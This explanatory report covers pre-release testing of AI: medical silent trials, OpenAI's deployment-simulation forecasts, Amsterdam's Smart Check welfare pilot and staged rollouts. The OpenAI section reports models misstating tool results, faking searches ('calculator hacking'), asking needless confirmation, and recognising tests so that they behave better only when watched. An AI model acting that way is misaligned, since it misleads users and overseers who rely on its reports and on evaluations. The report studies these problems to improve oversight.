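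The paper's other figures need more care, because nobody checked which of the 13,802 people had cancer. Bramley and colleagues assumed that 1% did, and estimated that the 32-item list has a specificity of 79% and that 4.4% of the X-rays it flags show cancer. When they varied the assumed rate from 0.5% to 2%, the specificity barely changed, because nearly everybody is free of cancer at any of these rates. But by the same arithmetic, the share of flagged X-rays that show cancer would range from about 2% to 9%. The paper also estimates that 99.95% of unflagged people would be free of cancer, but at the assumed 1% rate, that figure would be 99% even for a program that flagged nobody.

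The 95.9% in the table covers only cancers where the original radiologist had reported something abnormal, so it doesn't measure whether the program finds cancers that radiologists overlook. The team also used these X-rays to choose the list, and describes the result as calibration rather than independent validation. The authors' affiliations include Annalise and Sectra, the company whose platform ran the program.

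The people with cancer were also twelve years older on average than the other group, so arthritis and curvature of the spine were more common among them. A list based on frequencies alone could have moved people up the queue because of age-related back conditions, which is a good reason to have clinicians vet the list.

### What hidden predictions leave out

A scoping review by Lana Tikhomirov and co-authors, described in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), found that hospitals vary widely in how they run silent trials and how they measure success. Some trials reported technical scores that were of no clinical use. Others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. El Arab and colleagues call the evidence from this stage "conceptually unsettled". No formal guidelines exist. Melissa McCradden,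 a co-author of the review who also worked on the Toronto trial, wants silent trials to become compulsory and leads a project to write guidance for them.

The main limit of a silent trial is that nobody can react to a hidden prediction, and better guidelines would not change that. At the Nairobi clinics, a silent trial could not have shown how often clinicians would disregard the warnings. Of the 44 families the Toronto team asked, 68% supported using AI in their care, but an opinion about a tool that nobody has used yet is a poor guide to behaviour. The Manchester trial left the queue in its usual order, so it could not measure the harm to patients whose X-rays would wait longer while others moved ahead.

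*AI as an intervention* therefore treats the silent trial as a way to measure how a model behaves, and leaves the model's effect on patients to later trials, preferably randomised ones. Corbin and colleagues built their system so that it can randomly withhold predictions when a model goes live, which would make a randomised trial possible.

### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

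A chatbot's developer has a similar problem before each release. Its usual tests consist of prompts that somebody wrote or picked because they were likely to cause trouble, so they can't tell the developer how often trouble will occur among ordinary users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, all from OpenAI, tried to forecast those rates with a method they call deployment simulation:

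1. Draw a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model, the candidate, write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. For each kind of misbehaviour, have a grading program with fixed instructions count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
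5. After release, run the same grading program on real conversations with the new model and compare.

Suppose a user asks the current model for a soup recipe, receives one, and then asks for quantities for eight people. The candidate model gets the exchange up to and including the second request and writes its own answer, which the user never sees.

The study drew on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026. OpenAI removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. It left out business customers, programmers using its coding tool and any conversation with an attached file, so the rates cover only part of how people use these models. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional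 dependence, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, did the grading.

### How good the forecasts were

The researchers first tested whether the simulation could predict which misbehaviours would become more common and which would become less common. They compared it with OpenAI's set of difficult prompts, which are real messages that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases and nine kinds of harmful content, the true rate changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%).

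The difficult prompts led to six wrong predictions, three of them about extremism. No model failed on any of the extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change, which the researchers scored as wrong. Without these three cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the difficult prompts in 7. A developer also can't know before release which rates will change by 1.5-fold, so the small changes matter too. Over all 27 cases, including those small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

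The simulation was less successful at forecasting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, its average score was no better than that of assuming the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one (p = 0.66). The simulation was more accurate than that assumption for 11 of the 20 misbehaviours, made up of 8 of the 11 whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold and only 3 of the other 9.

The table gives some of the successes and failures, as cases per 100,000 replies.

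| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting invented facts as true | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

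The first row is the strongest evidence for the method. False claims about tools tripled, and the simulation forecast this almost exactly, whereas a forecast of no change would have been far off. The last row shows the worst forecast, for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do a sum while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. The simulation forecast that this would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled, to 21 times the predicted rate. Williams and colleagues concede that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

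Across three releases, forecast and true rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here because some misbehaviours are a hundred times more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast will put them in roughly the right order. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat the rates of GPT-5.2.

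The team registered its forecasts and statistical tests publicly in March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. Those forecasts did not significantly beat either rival. In April, after the release but before looking at the results, the team improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, which clearly beat the difficult prompts (p = 0.006). It then found a mistake in its calculation for the difficult prompts, and correcting it weakened the result to p = 0.047. The team does not count the corrected result as confirmation, because it made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

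The search for new kinds of misbehaviour has had only one real test. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers showed afterwards that their automated search would have caught it before release. For GPT-5.4, they searched about 700,000 real conversations and found nothing new. They conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 replies per 100,000, assuming the search catches every behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. A simulation of this size can miss rarer failures.

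### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real one, for example if web search works differently in the replay. It can also be wrong because people's conversations with the new model differ from those with the old one. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by running GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations people had had with it.

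Suppose the original forecast, made with GPT-5.2's conversations, was 10 cases per 100,000. Replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 15, and the true rate is 60. The change in conversations accounts for a factor of 1.5, because only the conversations differ between the two replays. The environment accounts for a factor of 4, because only the environment differs between the second replay and real use. Together they make the sixfold error. One factor can also raise the rate while the other lowers it, so a forecast that looks accurate may contain two errors that partly cancel out.

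For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mostly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software than the real service uses. They say they have since fixed this, but the published ChatGPT forecasts don't include the fix.

The comparison also gives some evidence of how people react to a new model, which a hospital's silent trial can't measure. People may write differently to a new model because its earlier replies were different, and that effect is part of the change in conversations. It was apparently modest for these releases. A model with quite new abilities might change people's behaviour much more, and the researchers warn against assuming that their results would apply to it.

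Misbehaviour rates also varied over a single model's life, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. The team had sampled conversations from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones might have given better forecasts. However, updates to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison.

#### Tools that touch the outside world

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model can edit files or send messages. A coding task may involve hundreds of such actions, and letting an unreleased model perform them on live systems could cause the damage the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model simulate the systems' response to each action. They gave this second model the record of the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses, and read-only access to network services.

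The team tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulation lacked the extra information and 49.5% of the time when the simulation had all of it. Guessing would give 50%. However, GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated responses, and the team had spent eight rounds adjusting the instructions of both simulator and judge, so a different judge might detect differences that this one missed. More reassuringly, replaying GPT-5.4's own sessions gave rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real sessions.

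### Models that recognise a test

A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that its input comes from a test. If it then behaves better than it would with a real user, the test result is misleadingly good. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of some tests of its models' conduct.

A model's ability to recognise tests, known as evaluation awareness, can also make a remedy look better than it is. OpenAI trained its o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as hiding what it was doing, and the rate of these actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. The company cautioned that the models' growing evaluation awareness may have distorted the result. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn, who worked on the study, says that some of the training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Part of the improvement could therefore come from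 o3 avoiding covert actions only when it recognises a test.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a transcript came from a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test of its conduct, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how somebody might be supervising or scoring it.

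| Measure | Real conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classifies the transcript as a test | 5.4% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Model states in its reasoning that it is in a test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% (tests of conduct only) |
| Model reasons about supervision or scoring | 0.12% | 0.8% to 76.0% |

Conventional tests were easy to recognise from their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". A simulated deployment has few such clues, because real people wrote the messages for their own reasons. On all three measures, the simulated deployment's rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. The separate copy even mistook some real conversations for tests, mostly when people were trying out what the model could do or wanted help with schoolwork.

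In that experiment, GPT-5.2 continued its own old conversations. In a real forecast, the candidate continues conversations in which an older model wrote the earlier replies, and it might notice that the style isn't its own. The GPT-5.4 forecast suggests this was not a serious problem, since the simulation predicted 2.7 statements of evaluation awareness per 100,000 replies and the true rate was 2.2. But the second and third measures catch only suspicions that a model puts into its written reasoning, so a model that learned to leave those suspicions out would look unaware.

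### What outsiders can check

OpenAI invented this method, tested it on its own models and used another of its models to grade the results. The team published its failures and corrections, including those that made the method look worse. But nobody outside the company can repeat the main experiment, because the conversations are private. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get this kind of evidence, and it looked for a public substitute.

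Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their conversations be published. They had each of three newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting forecasts of misbehavior were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

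Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, and some misbehaviour is hard to recognise without it. When the grader saw only the replies, the average error for misleading conduct rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

An independent group could therefore use WildChat to compare models from several companies on the same conversations, which private data rarely allow. The evidence that this works comes only from OpenAI's models, and WildChat may suit them unusually well because its users were talking to ChatGPT. WildChat also contains nothing like a modern coding session. Outsiders can make forecasts this way, but only the company has the records to check them.

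## The Amsterdam welfare pilot

Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam built a program called Smart Check to decide which welfare applications its investigators should look into. The city tested it for bias, corrected the bias it found, and put it into real use. Within months a different bias appeared, and the city abandoned the program.

### What the city hoped to gain

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city official quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Applicants may be waiting for money during an investigation. The city wanted Smart Check to make the first selection instead of the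 caseworker, so that investigators would examine fewer people and find errors in a larger share of them.

The city projected that the program would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. People who receive too much welfare have to pay it back, and Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes preventing such debts as the main aim, ahead of catching fraudsters.

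Officials also knew that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over it in 2021. Amsterdam therefore consulted widely, and its data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

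In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, asked the city to stop the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and several other variables in response to the council's criticisms, but continued the project.

### Fifteen facts and 3,400 investigations

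Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including assets, earlier benefit applications and the number of addresses on file. It did not use sex, nationality or age, and its designers avoided postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The model was an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each fact, so staff can see what pushed a score up. The program flagged any application with a score above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

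*Researchworthiness*, the program's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, sets out three steps between a flag and a possible refusal. One enforcement employee checked whether the application deserved an investigation, another carried it out, and someone in a different department made the final decision.

The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. The labels were selective because the records covered only people whom somebody had already decided to investigate. The city also admitted that whether a case had been "investigation-worthy" was partly a matter of opinion. More than half of the training cases carried that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

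### The first test

In May 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western nationality. It wrongly flagged men 14% more often than women.

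Lighthouse Reports gives the first model's error measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants as percentages. The counts per 1,000 people in the table are calculated from these.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Rightly flagged | 209 | 354 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Missed | 261 | 243 |
| Rightly left alone | 393 | 226 |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
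| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first two measures but Dutch applicants worse by the third, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake. The model could not have equalised all three unless it never flagged anyone wrongly. The false positive rate is the false positive share divided by the fraction of the group with nothing to investigate. That fraction was 53% for Dutch applicants and 40% for non-Dutch applicants, so equal shares would have meant a higher rate for non-Dutch applicants.

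The city chose to equalise the false positive share. Officials reasoned that unnecessary investigations do harm and that each group should bear the same amount of it. They rejected the false discovery rate because they saw it as a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of its effect on vulnerable people.

The false positive share also has a weakness, because it counts everyone in the group, including people whose applications did need investigating. If the model had wrongly flagged 137 people per 1,000 in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would still have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant.

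#### The caseworkers' own bias

The city also measured its caseworkers' errors, which organisations rarely do before they bring in a program. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, the reverse of the model's pattern.

The caseworkers' bias may have produced the model's. If caseworkers send investigators many Dutch applicants on weak grounds, the investigators will clear most of them. A model trained on those results will then learn to rate other applicants as riskier, even if errors are equally common in both groups. The same reasoning applies to women and men. This explanation fits the figures, but nobody has tested it, and a test would have required investigating people chosen at random.

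### Reweighting the records

The Smart Check team knew the city would cancel the project if they could not remove the bias against migrants, so they changed how much each training case counted. For example, imagined data might contain 100 people with a Western nationality, 40 of them labelled worth investigating, and 100 with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them with that label.

1. Find the share of the label in the whole dataset. Here it is 100 out of 200, or half.
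2. Work out how many people each group would have with and without the label if nationality made no difference. Here it is 50 of each.
3. Divide that number by the actual one to get a weight. Among people worth investigating, Western cases get 50/40 = 1.25 and non-Western cases get 50/60 = 0.83. Among the rest, Western cases get 0.83 and non-Western cases get 1.25.
4. Train the model again, multiplying each error by the weight of the case.

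With these weights, half of each group counts as worth investigating. Using, say, the number of addresses as a stand-in for nationality no longer helps the model's predictions. The formula is the textbook version of the method, and each of the city's four weights moved in the same direction as the formula's.

Reweighting does not change any labels. It evens out a difference between groups whether the difference came from prejudiced records or from how people actually fill in their forms, and the person setting the weights has to decide which is more plausible.

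On the test data, it did what the city wanted. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, as did Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents with nothing to investigate had already been more likely than other people to be flagged, and that gap widened too. The city missed this because it had not checked for bias against parents.

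Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot, the city said in the Algorithm Register that the model treated people more equally than current practice on almost every sensitive characteristic.

### The results reverse

During the 2023 pilot, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a flag could now lead to an investigation with consequences for the applicant. The city wanted to know whether the model was fair and whether it was better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

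In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. It also wrongly flagged Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch nationals. Both biases were the reverse of the first model's. Lighthouse Reports found that the model flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and that the share of flagged applications that deserved investigation had barely changed. The program would therefore have increased the number of needless investigations, which it was meant to reduce.

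### Why the test did not predict this

#### Too many flags

The number of flags is the easiest failure to explain. The model learned from data in which more than half the cases were worth investigating, but was then used on applicants of whom few were, a change called label shift. Among Dutch applicants, the first model caught 44% of the cases worth investigating and wrongly flagged 26% of the others. At those rates, if only 70 applications in 1,000 were worth investigating, it would flag 31 of those and 240 others, so 89% of its flags would be wrong instead of 40%.

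This is only an illustration, because 7% is the share that caseworkers flagged, and nobody knows the true share. But Lighthouse Reports reaches a similar conclusion from the pilot data, in which wrong flags had become much more common relative to missed cases. The cut-off of 0.56 was too low, and the city could easily have raised it.

Label shift does not explain why the bias changed direction, though. If the reweighted model wrongly flagged 15% of both Dutch and non-Dutch people in the test data, its false positive rate was 28% for Dutch people and 37% for non-Dutch people, because only 53% of the Dutch people and 40% of the non-Dutch people had nothing to investigate. If those rates held in the pilot, and 93% of each group had nothing to investigate, the model would wrongly flag 26% of Dutch applicants and 35% of non-Dutch applicants. It would then be biased against non-Dutch applicants,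 but the pilot found bias against Dutch applicants.

Raising the cut-off might have narrowed the pilot's gap or widened it, depending on how each group's scores were spread.

#### Opinions as labels

The pilot counted a flag as wrong if enforcement staff judged it unnecessary, so a change in their judgement would look like a change in the model. The re-examination in the first test had no consequences for anybody, but in the pilot the staff were deciding real cases and may have been stricter with some applicants or more lenient with others.

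The pilot was biased against women and Dutch nationals, as the city had found its caseworkers to be. If enforcement staff tended to clear women and Dutch nationals more readily than others with similar files, any selection method would appear to flag those groups wrongly. This explanation is speculation, but the city could have tested it by having several employees review the same files with names and nationalities removed.

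#### A correction for nationality only

The reweighting covered only nationality. The first model's bias against men remained afterwards, and nothing in the new training was designed to keep men's and women's errors equal. A change in the applicants or in the weight of a few facts could therefore have moved the gap between them in either direction. This helps explain the result for women, but not the result for Dutch nationals, because the reweighting did cover nationality.

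Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that the model could treat migrants equally overall but still treat migrant women, or migrant women in certain postcodes, unequally. The pilot was too small to detect such differences reliably. Dividing 1,600 people by sex, nationality and parenthood gives eight groups of 200 on average. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of a group that size, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way.

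#### Chance

Even the difference between men and women may have been due to chance. If the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men (120 people), a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, or about 146 people. The difference of 3.3 percentage points would have a standard error of about 1.9 points, giving a z of about 1.8, which is below the usual 1.96 threshold for statistical significance. If the model treated men and women equally, a gap this large would still appear about 8% of the time.

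If the false positive share for men were 30% instead of 15%, the same relative difference would give a z-score of about 2.8, which would rarely occur by chance. The true share may well have been above 15%, because the pilot produced many wrong flags.

Lighthouse Reports also compared people in eight ways, using sex, three age cutoffs, two definitions of nationality and two of parenthood. If the eight comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one reaching the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by luck would be about a third. Because they overlap, the actual chance is somewhat lower.

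The model may still have been biased against women. Under the 15% assumption, the data are compatible with no difference between men and women, but also with a model that wrongly flags women almost 50% more often than men. The city would have needed about 2,000 men and 2,000 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 22%.

Chance and a change in the staff's standards seem the most likely reasons for the reversal, since the other explanations either predict the wrong direction or account for only one of the two groups. There is too little evidence to choose between these two.

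### Two versions of the pilot

The two fullest accounts come from the same journalistic investigation, but they differ on how the city ran the pilot. Lighthouse Reports dates it from June to August 2023 and says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' selection, leaving the city nothing to compare it with. Pulitzer Center gives March 2023 as the planned start and describes a human reviewing each application at the same time as the model.

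The city's own pages give two more date ranges for the pilot. The Algorithm Register lists April to July, and openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, lists April to August. The pilot may have been planned for March and then delayed.

The disagreement about caseworkers matters more. If a caseworker judged each application without seeing the model's score, the city could compare two decisions about the same person and count the applicants wrongly flagged by only the model or only the caseworker. If the model replaced the caseworkers, the city could compare the model's results only with those from an earlier period, when the applicants, the economy and the staff's standards may have been different. A finding that the model was "no better than a human" is much stronger in the first case.

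The register's description may explain the confusion. An enforcement employee looked at every application the model flagged, but only after the flag, so the employee's view was not independent. Staff who handled the unflagged applications could still refer one for investigation, but an error they also overlooked would never enter the records, so the count of the model's missed cases would be too low.

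The accounts also differ on the results. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the city's final evaluation found that the model appeared to do better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The journalists, however, found that investigations increased and accuracy hardly improved. Given the calculation above, an inconclusive bias analysis is to be expected from 1,600 applications.

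The journalists published their code and data, so their figures deserve more trust on the first point. Their access was unusual but incomplete. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that privacy law barred the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and returned the totals. When the city repeated parts of its earlier analysis, it could not reproduce the original split between training and test data, and its figures for the reweighted model did not quite match those in its bias report.

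### The argument over stopping

In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, told the city council that he was ending the pilot. He later explained that he would have found it very hard to justify a program that had shown "enormous bias". The council agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city roughly estimated that the project cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

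#### More time

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, agreed that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. He and others on the team did not think this was a reason to scrap it. They wanted about 12 more months to test and refine it.

The numbers partly support them. If the pilot lasted three to five months, the city would have received 3,800 to 6,400 applications in a year at the same pace, roughly the number it needed to tell a real difference of 22% from chance. The excess of flags also had an obvious fix.

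However, a longer pilot would have exposed thousands more people to a model that the city already suspected of bias. A silent trial, in which caseworkers decided as before without seeing the model's scores, could have gathered much of the same evidence without that risk. Investigators would still have had to examine some extra applications, but the first test had shown that they could do so without consequences for the applicants.

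#### No pilot at all

De Zwart thought the city should never have tried the model on real people. In his view, officials had used every tool that advocates of responsible AI recommend and had still gone ahead with a fundamentally bad idea. He questioned whether a government may treat somebody as a risk because of patterns in other people's past behaviour. According to openresearch.amsterdam, he advised the city in November 2023 to stop the program because it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and nobody had shown that it was useful enough to justify that risk.

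A larger sample would not answer this objection, because even a perfectly balanced model would select people for intrusive checks based on statistics about others. But caseworkers also form suspicions from experience with earlier applicants, so the objection is strongest against profiling in general. Those who make it against Smart Check alone have to explain what harm the program adds. Henk Kroon, who helps welfare recipients in Amsterdam, gave one answer when he said that officials can hide behind a computer system and that its errors become harder to correct.

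Lawyers disagree about whether such profiling is legal. European data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated profiling. The Dutch data protection authority advised in October 2024 that public bodies may use risk profiles without a specific law if they meet five conditions:

- They have investigated the risk of discrimination and dealt with it.
- They check regularly whether discrimination occurs anyway.
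- Nothing happens to a person until a human has made a meaningful assessment.
- The profile has no other significant effects automatically.
- The people concerned can find out about it.

Çapkurt (2025) argues in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering op basis van de AVG* that the advice is questionable, partly because it overlooks further requirements in European human rights law. Amsterdam would have struggled to meet the second condition even under the authority's more permissive standard, because its pilot was too small to show whether discrimination was occurring.

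#### Back to the caseworkers

When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to a selection process that its own analysis had found biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, found this hard to accept. He pointed out that De Zwart's concerns about layered, hidden biases also apply to caseworkers, and that ending the pilot meant choosing to keep their biases. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on ethical AI, asked why people hold programs to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias the city had made no systematic attempt to correct.

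Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated, and her group had always said so. The group wanted the city to spend its effort on benefits that lag behind the cost of living, the paperwork recipients face and officials' distrust of them.

Berkers and Chen are right that an unfair program should be compared with the process it would replace. Caseworkers' bias is a reason to fix their process, but it justifies using a program only if the program does better. The pilot did not show that the model did better, and it could not have shown this reliably if the model really had replaced the caseworkers.

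In Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 letter to the council, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias because everyone has it. A second employee checks each decision on an application. He also announced a new pilot in which enforcement staff would add random checks to those prompted by suspicion. Random checks could show how common errors are among men and women, or among Dutch and non-Dutch people, which Smart Check's designers had no figures for when they trained it.

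## What a staged rollout can and cannot detect

Amsterdam's pilot of Smart Check had too few applicants to tell bias from chance. A staged rollout can reach many more people, and internet companies worked out much of the method for ordinary software.

### The procedure

1. The developer chooses what to measure, such as crashes, complaints or completed orders, and decides how much worse each figure may get before the release stops.
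2. A computer assigns a small random share of users to the new version and an equal share to a comparison group, which keeps the old one.
3. The developer compares the two groups as results come in.
4. If the new version does worse than the limit allows, the developer withdraws it. Otherwise more users get it, and the comparison starts again.

*Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) gives an example of a five-day release at Uber.

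| Share of users | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 100% |
| Comparison group | 1% | 5% | 20% | 50% | 0% |
| Old version, not counted | 98% | 90% | 60% | 0% | 0% |

The two groups grow together to avoid Simpson's paradox. Suppose that 80% of visits to the app end in an order on Friday and 60% on Saturday, whichever version people have. If the new version gets 100 visits on Friday and 900 on Saturday, while the old one gets 900 and 100, their overall order rates are 62% and 78%. The new version would appear to have lowered the order rate by 16 percentage points, even though it had no effect.

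Uber's engineers can expand a rollout on a fixed schedule or let a program set the size of each increase. One program calculates how many users are needed to detect the smallest drop that matters. Another expands the rollout as fast as possible while keeping the risk of a large loss, such as losing orders from more than 1,000 users, below a set limit.

Zhao and colleagues compared these methods by replaying data from a harmless release 200 times, adding an artificial change of about 5% to the new version's results. The fixed timetable shown above took 58 hours on average to detect the change, and the risk-based program took 44. Zhao and colleagues still recommend starting with a timetable, because it is simple and engineers can see what it is doing. They also warn that a release with no alarms may still have a fault, because there may have been too few users to reveal it.

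### How many uses it takes to see a rare failure

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in every 10,000 uses. If p is the chance of failure in one use, the chance that n independent uses all go well is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one failure is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each use has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, a trial of 2,000 uses has an 18% chance of producing at least one failure (1 − 0.9999^2000). More than four in five such trials would end without one.

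For a 95% chance of seeing the failure, (1 − p)^n must fall to 5%. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which reaches 5% when pn is about 3. The developer therefore needs about 3/p uses, which here is 30,000. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also works in reverse. After n uses without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. At that confidence level, 2,000 uses without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 667.

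A developer needs many more uses to detect a failure that affects only a minority of users. If the failure happens once in 10,000 uses among the 5% of users who write in a particular dialect, and never among the rest, the developer needs 600,000 uses across all users. The table shows the chance of at least one failure on each day of a rollout, for a service with a million uses a day.

| Share with the new version | Uses that day | Failure can affect anyone | Failure affects only the 5% |
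|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 63% | 5% |
| 5% | 50,000 | 99% | 22% |
| 20% | 200,000 | nearly 100% | 63% |
| 50% | 500,000 | nearly 100% | 92% |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if somebody notices every failure. If users report only one failure in ten, the developer needs ten times as many uses. The figures also hold only if the uses are independent. A hundred people who each ask 300 questions provide 30,000 uses, but if the failure depends on who is asking, those uses may provide little more information than one question from each person.

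One failure also doesn't show that the new version is worse than the old one. If the old version fails once in 10,000 uses and the new one twice, a developer needs about 235,000 uses of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

### Checking the results every hour

A developer who wants to stop a harmful release quickly will want to check the results often, but the usual statistical tests are designed for a single check. At the 5% level, a test used once raises a false alarm for one harmless release in twenty. Each extra check increases the chance that random variation will produce a difference large enough to trigger a false alarm. With five evenly spaced checks the false alarm rate is about 14%, and with ten it is about 19%.

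*Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes how developers at Netflix kept rerunning statistical tests that were valid only if run once. The paper's simulation compared 100 pairs of groups that did not differ, testing after every new pair of observations up to 5,000. Two common tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the 100 comparisons. A sequential test, which accounts for repeated testing, raised none.

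Uber's sequential test calculates how many times more probable the data would be if the new version made a difference than if it made none. If the new version makes no difference, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with £1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching £20, however long the game lasts. So if the developer sets the alarm to go off only when the ratio reaches 20, at most 5% of releases that make no difference will ever trigger an alarm.

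The same reasoning gives a margin of error that stays valid at every look:

observed difference ± √[ V(V + τ)/τ × (−2 ln α − ln(V/(V + τ))) ]

Here α is the acceptable false alarm rate, and V is the variance of the observed difference. V shrinks as data accumulate. The developer sets τ to the square of the size of the difference they expect.

For example, suppose each group has 10,000 visits, 70% of visits end in an order, and the developer expects differences of about 2 percentage points. V is then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3/10,000 = 0.000042, and τ is 0.0004. With α at 5%, the margin is 2.0 points, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary test. The ordinary test would detect a drop of 1.6 points, but this one would not. Reducing the margin to 1.3 points would take about two and a half times as many visits, though a large fault would show up long before that.

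The calculation of V assumes visits are independent, but one person may open the app many times. Uber's system therefore divides users at random into ten parts and recalculates the result with each part left out in turn. If the result changes a lot, V must be larger. With this correction, hourly checks for a week raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

#### Faults that the average hides

Netflix's test compares the whole spread of results, because a fault can leave the average unchanged. If most films start slightly faster but a few take a very long time, the average wait may stay the same while people with slow connections give up.

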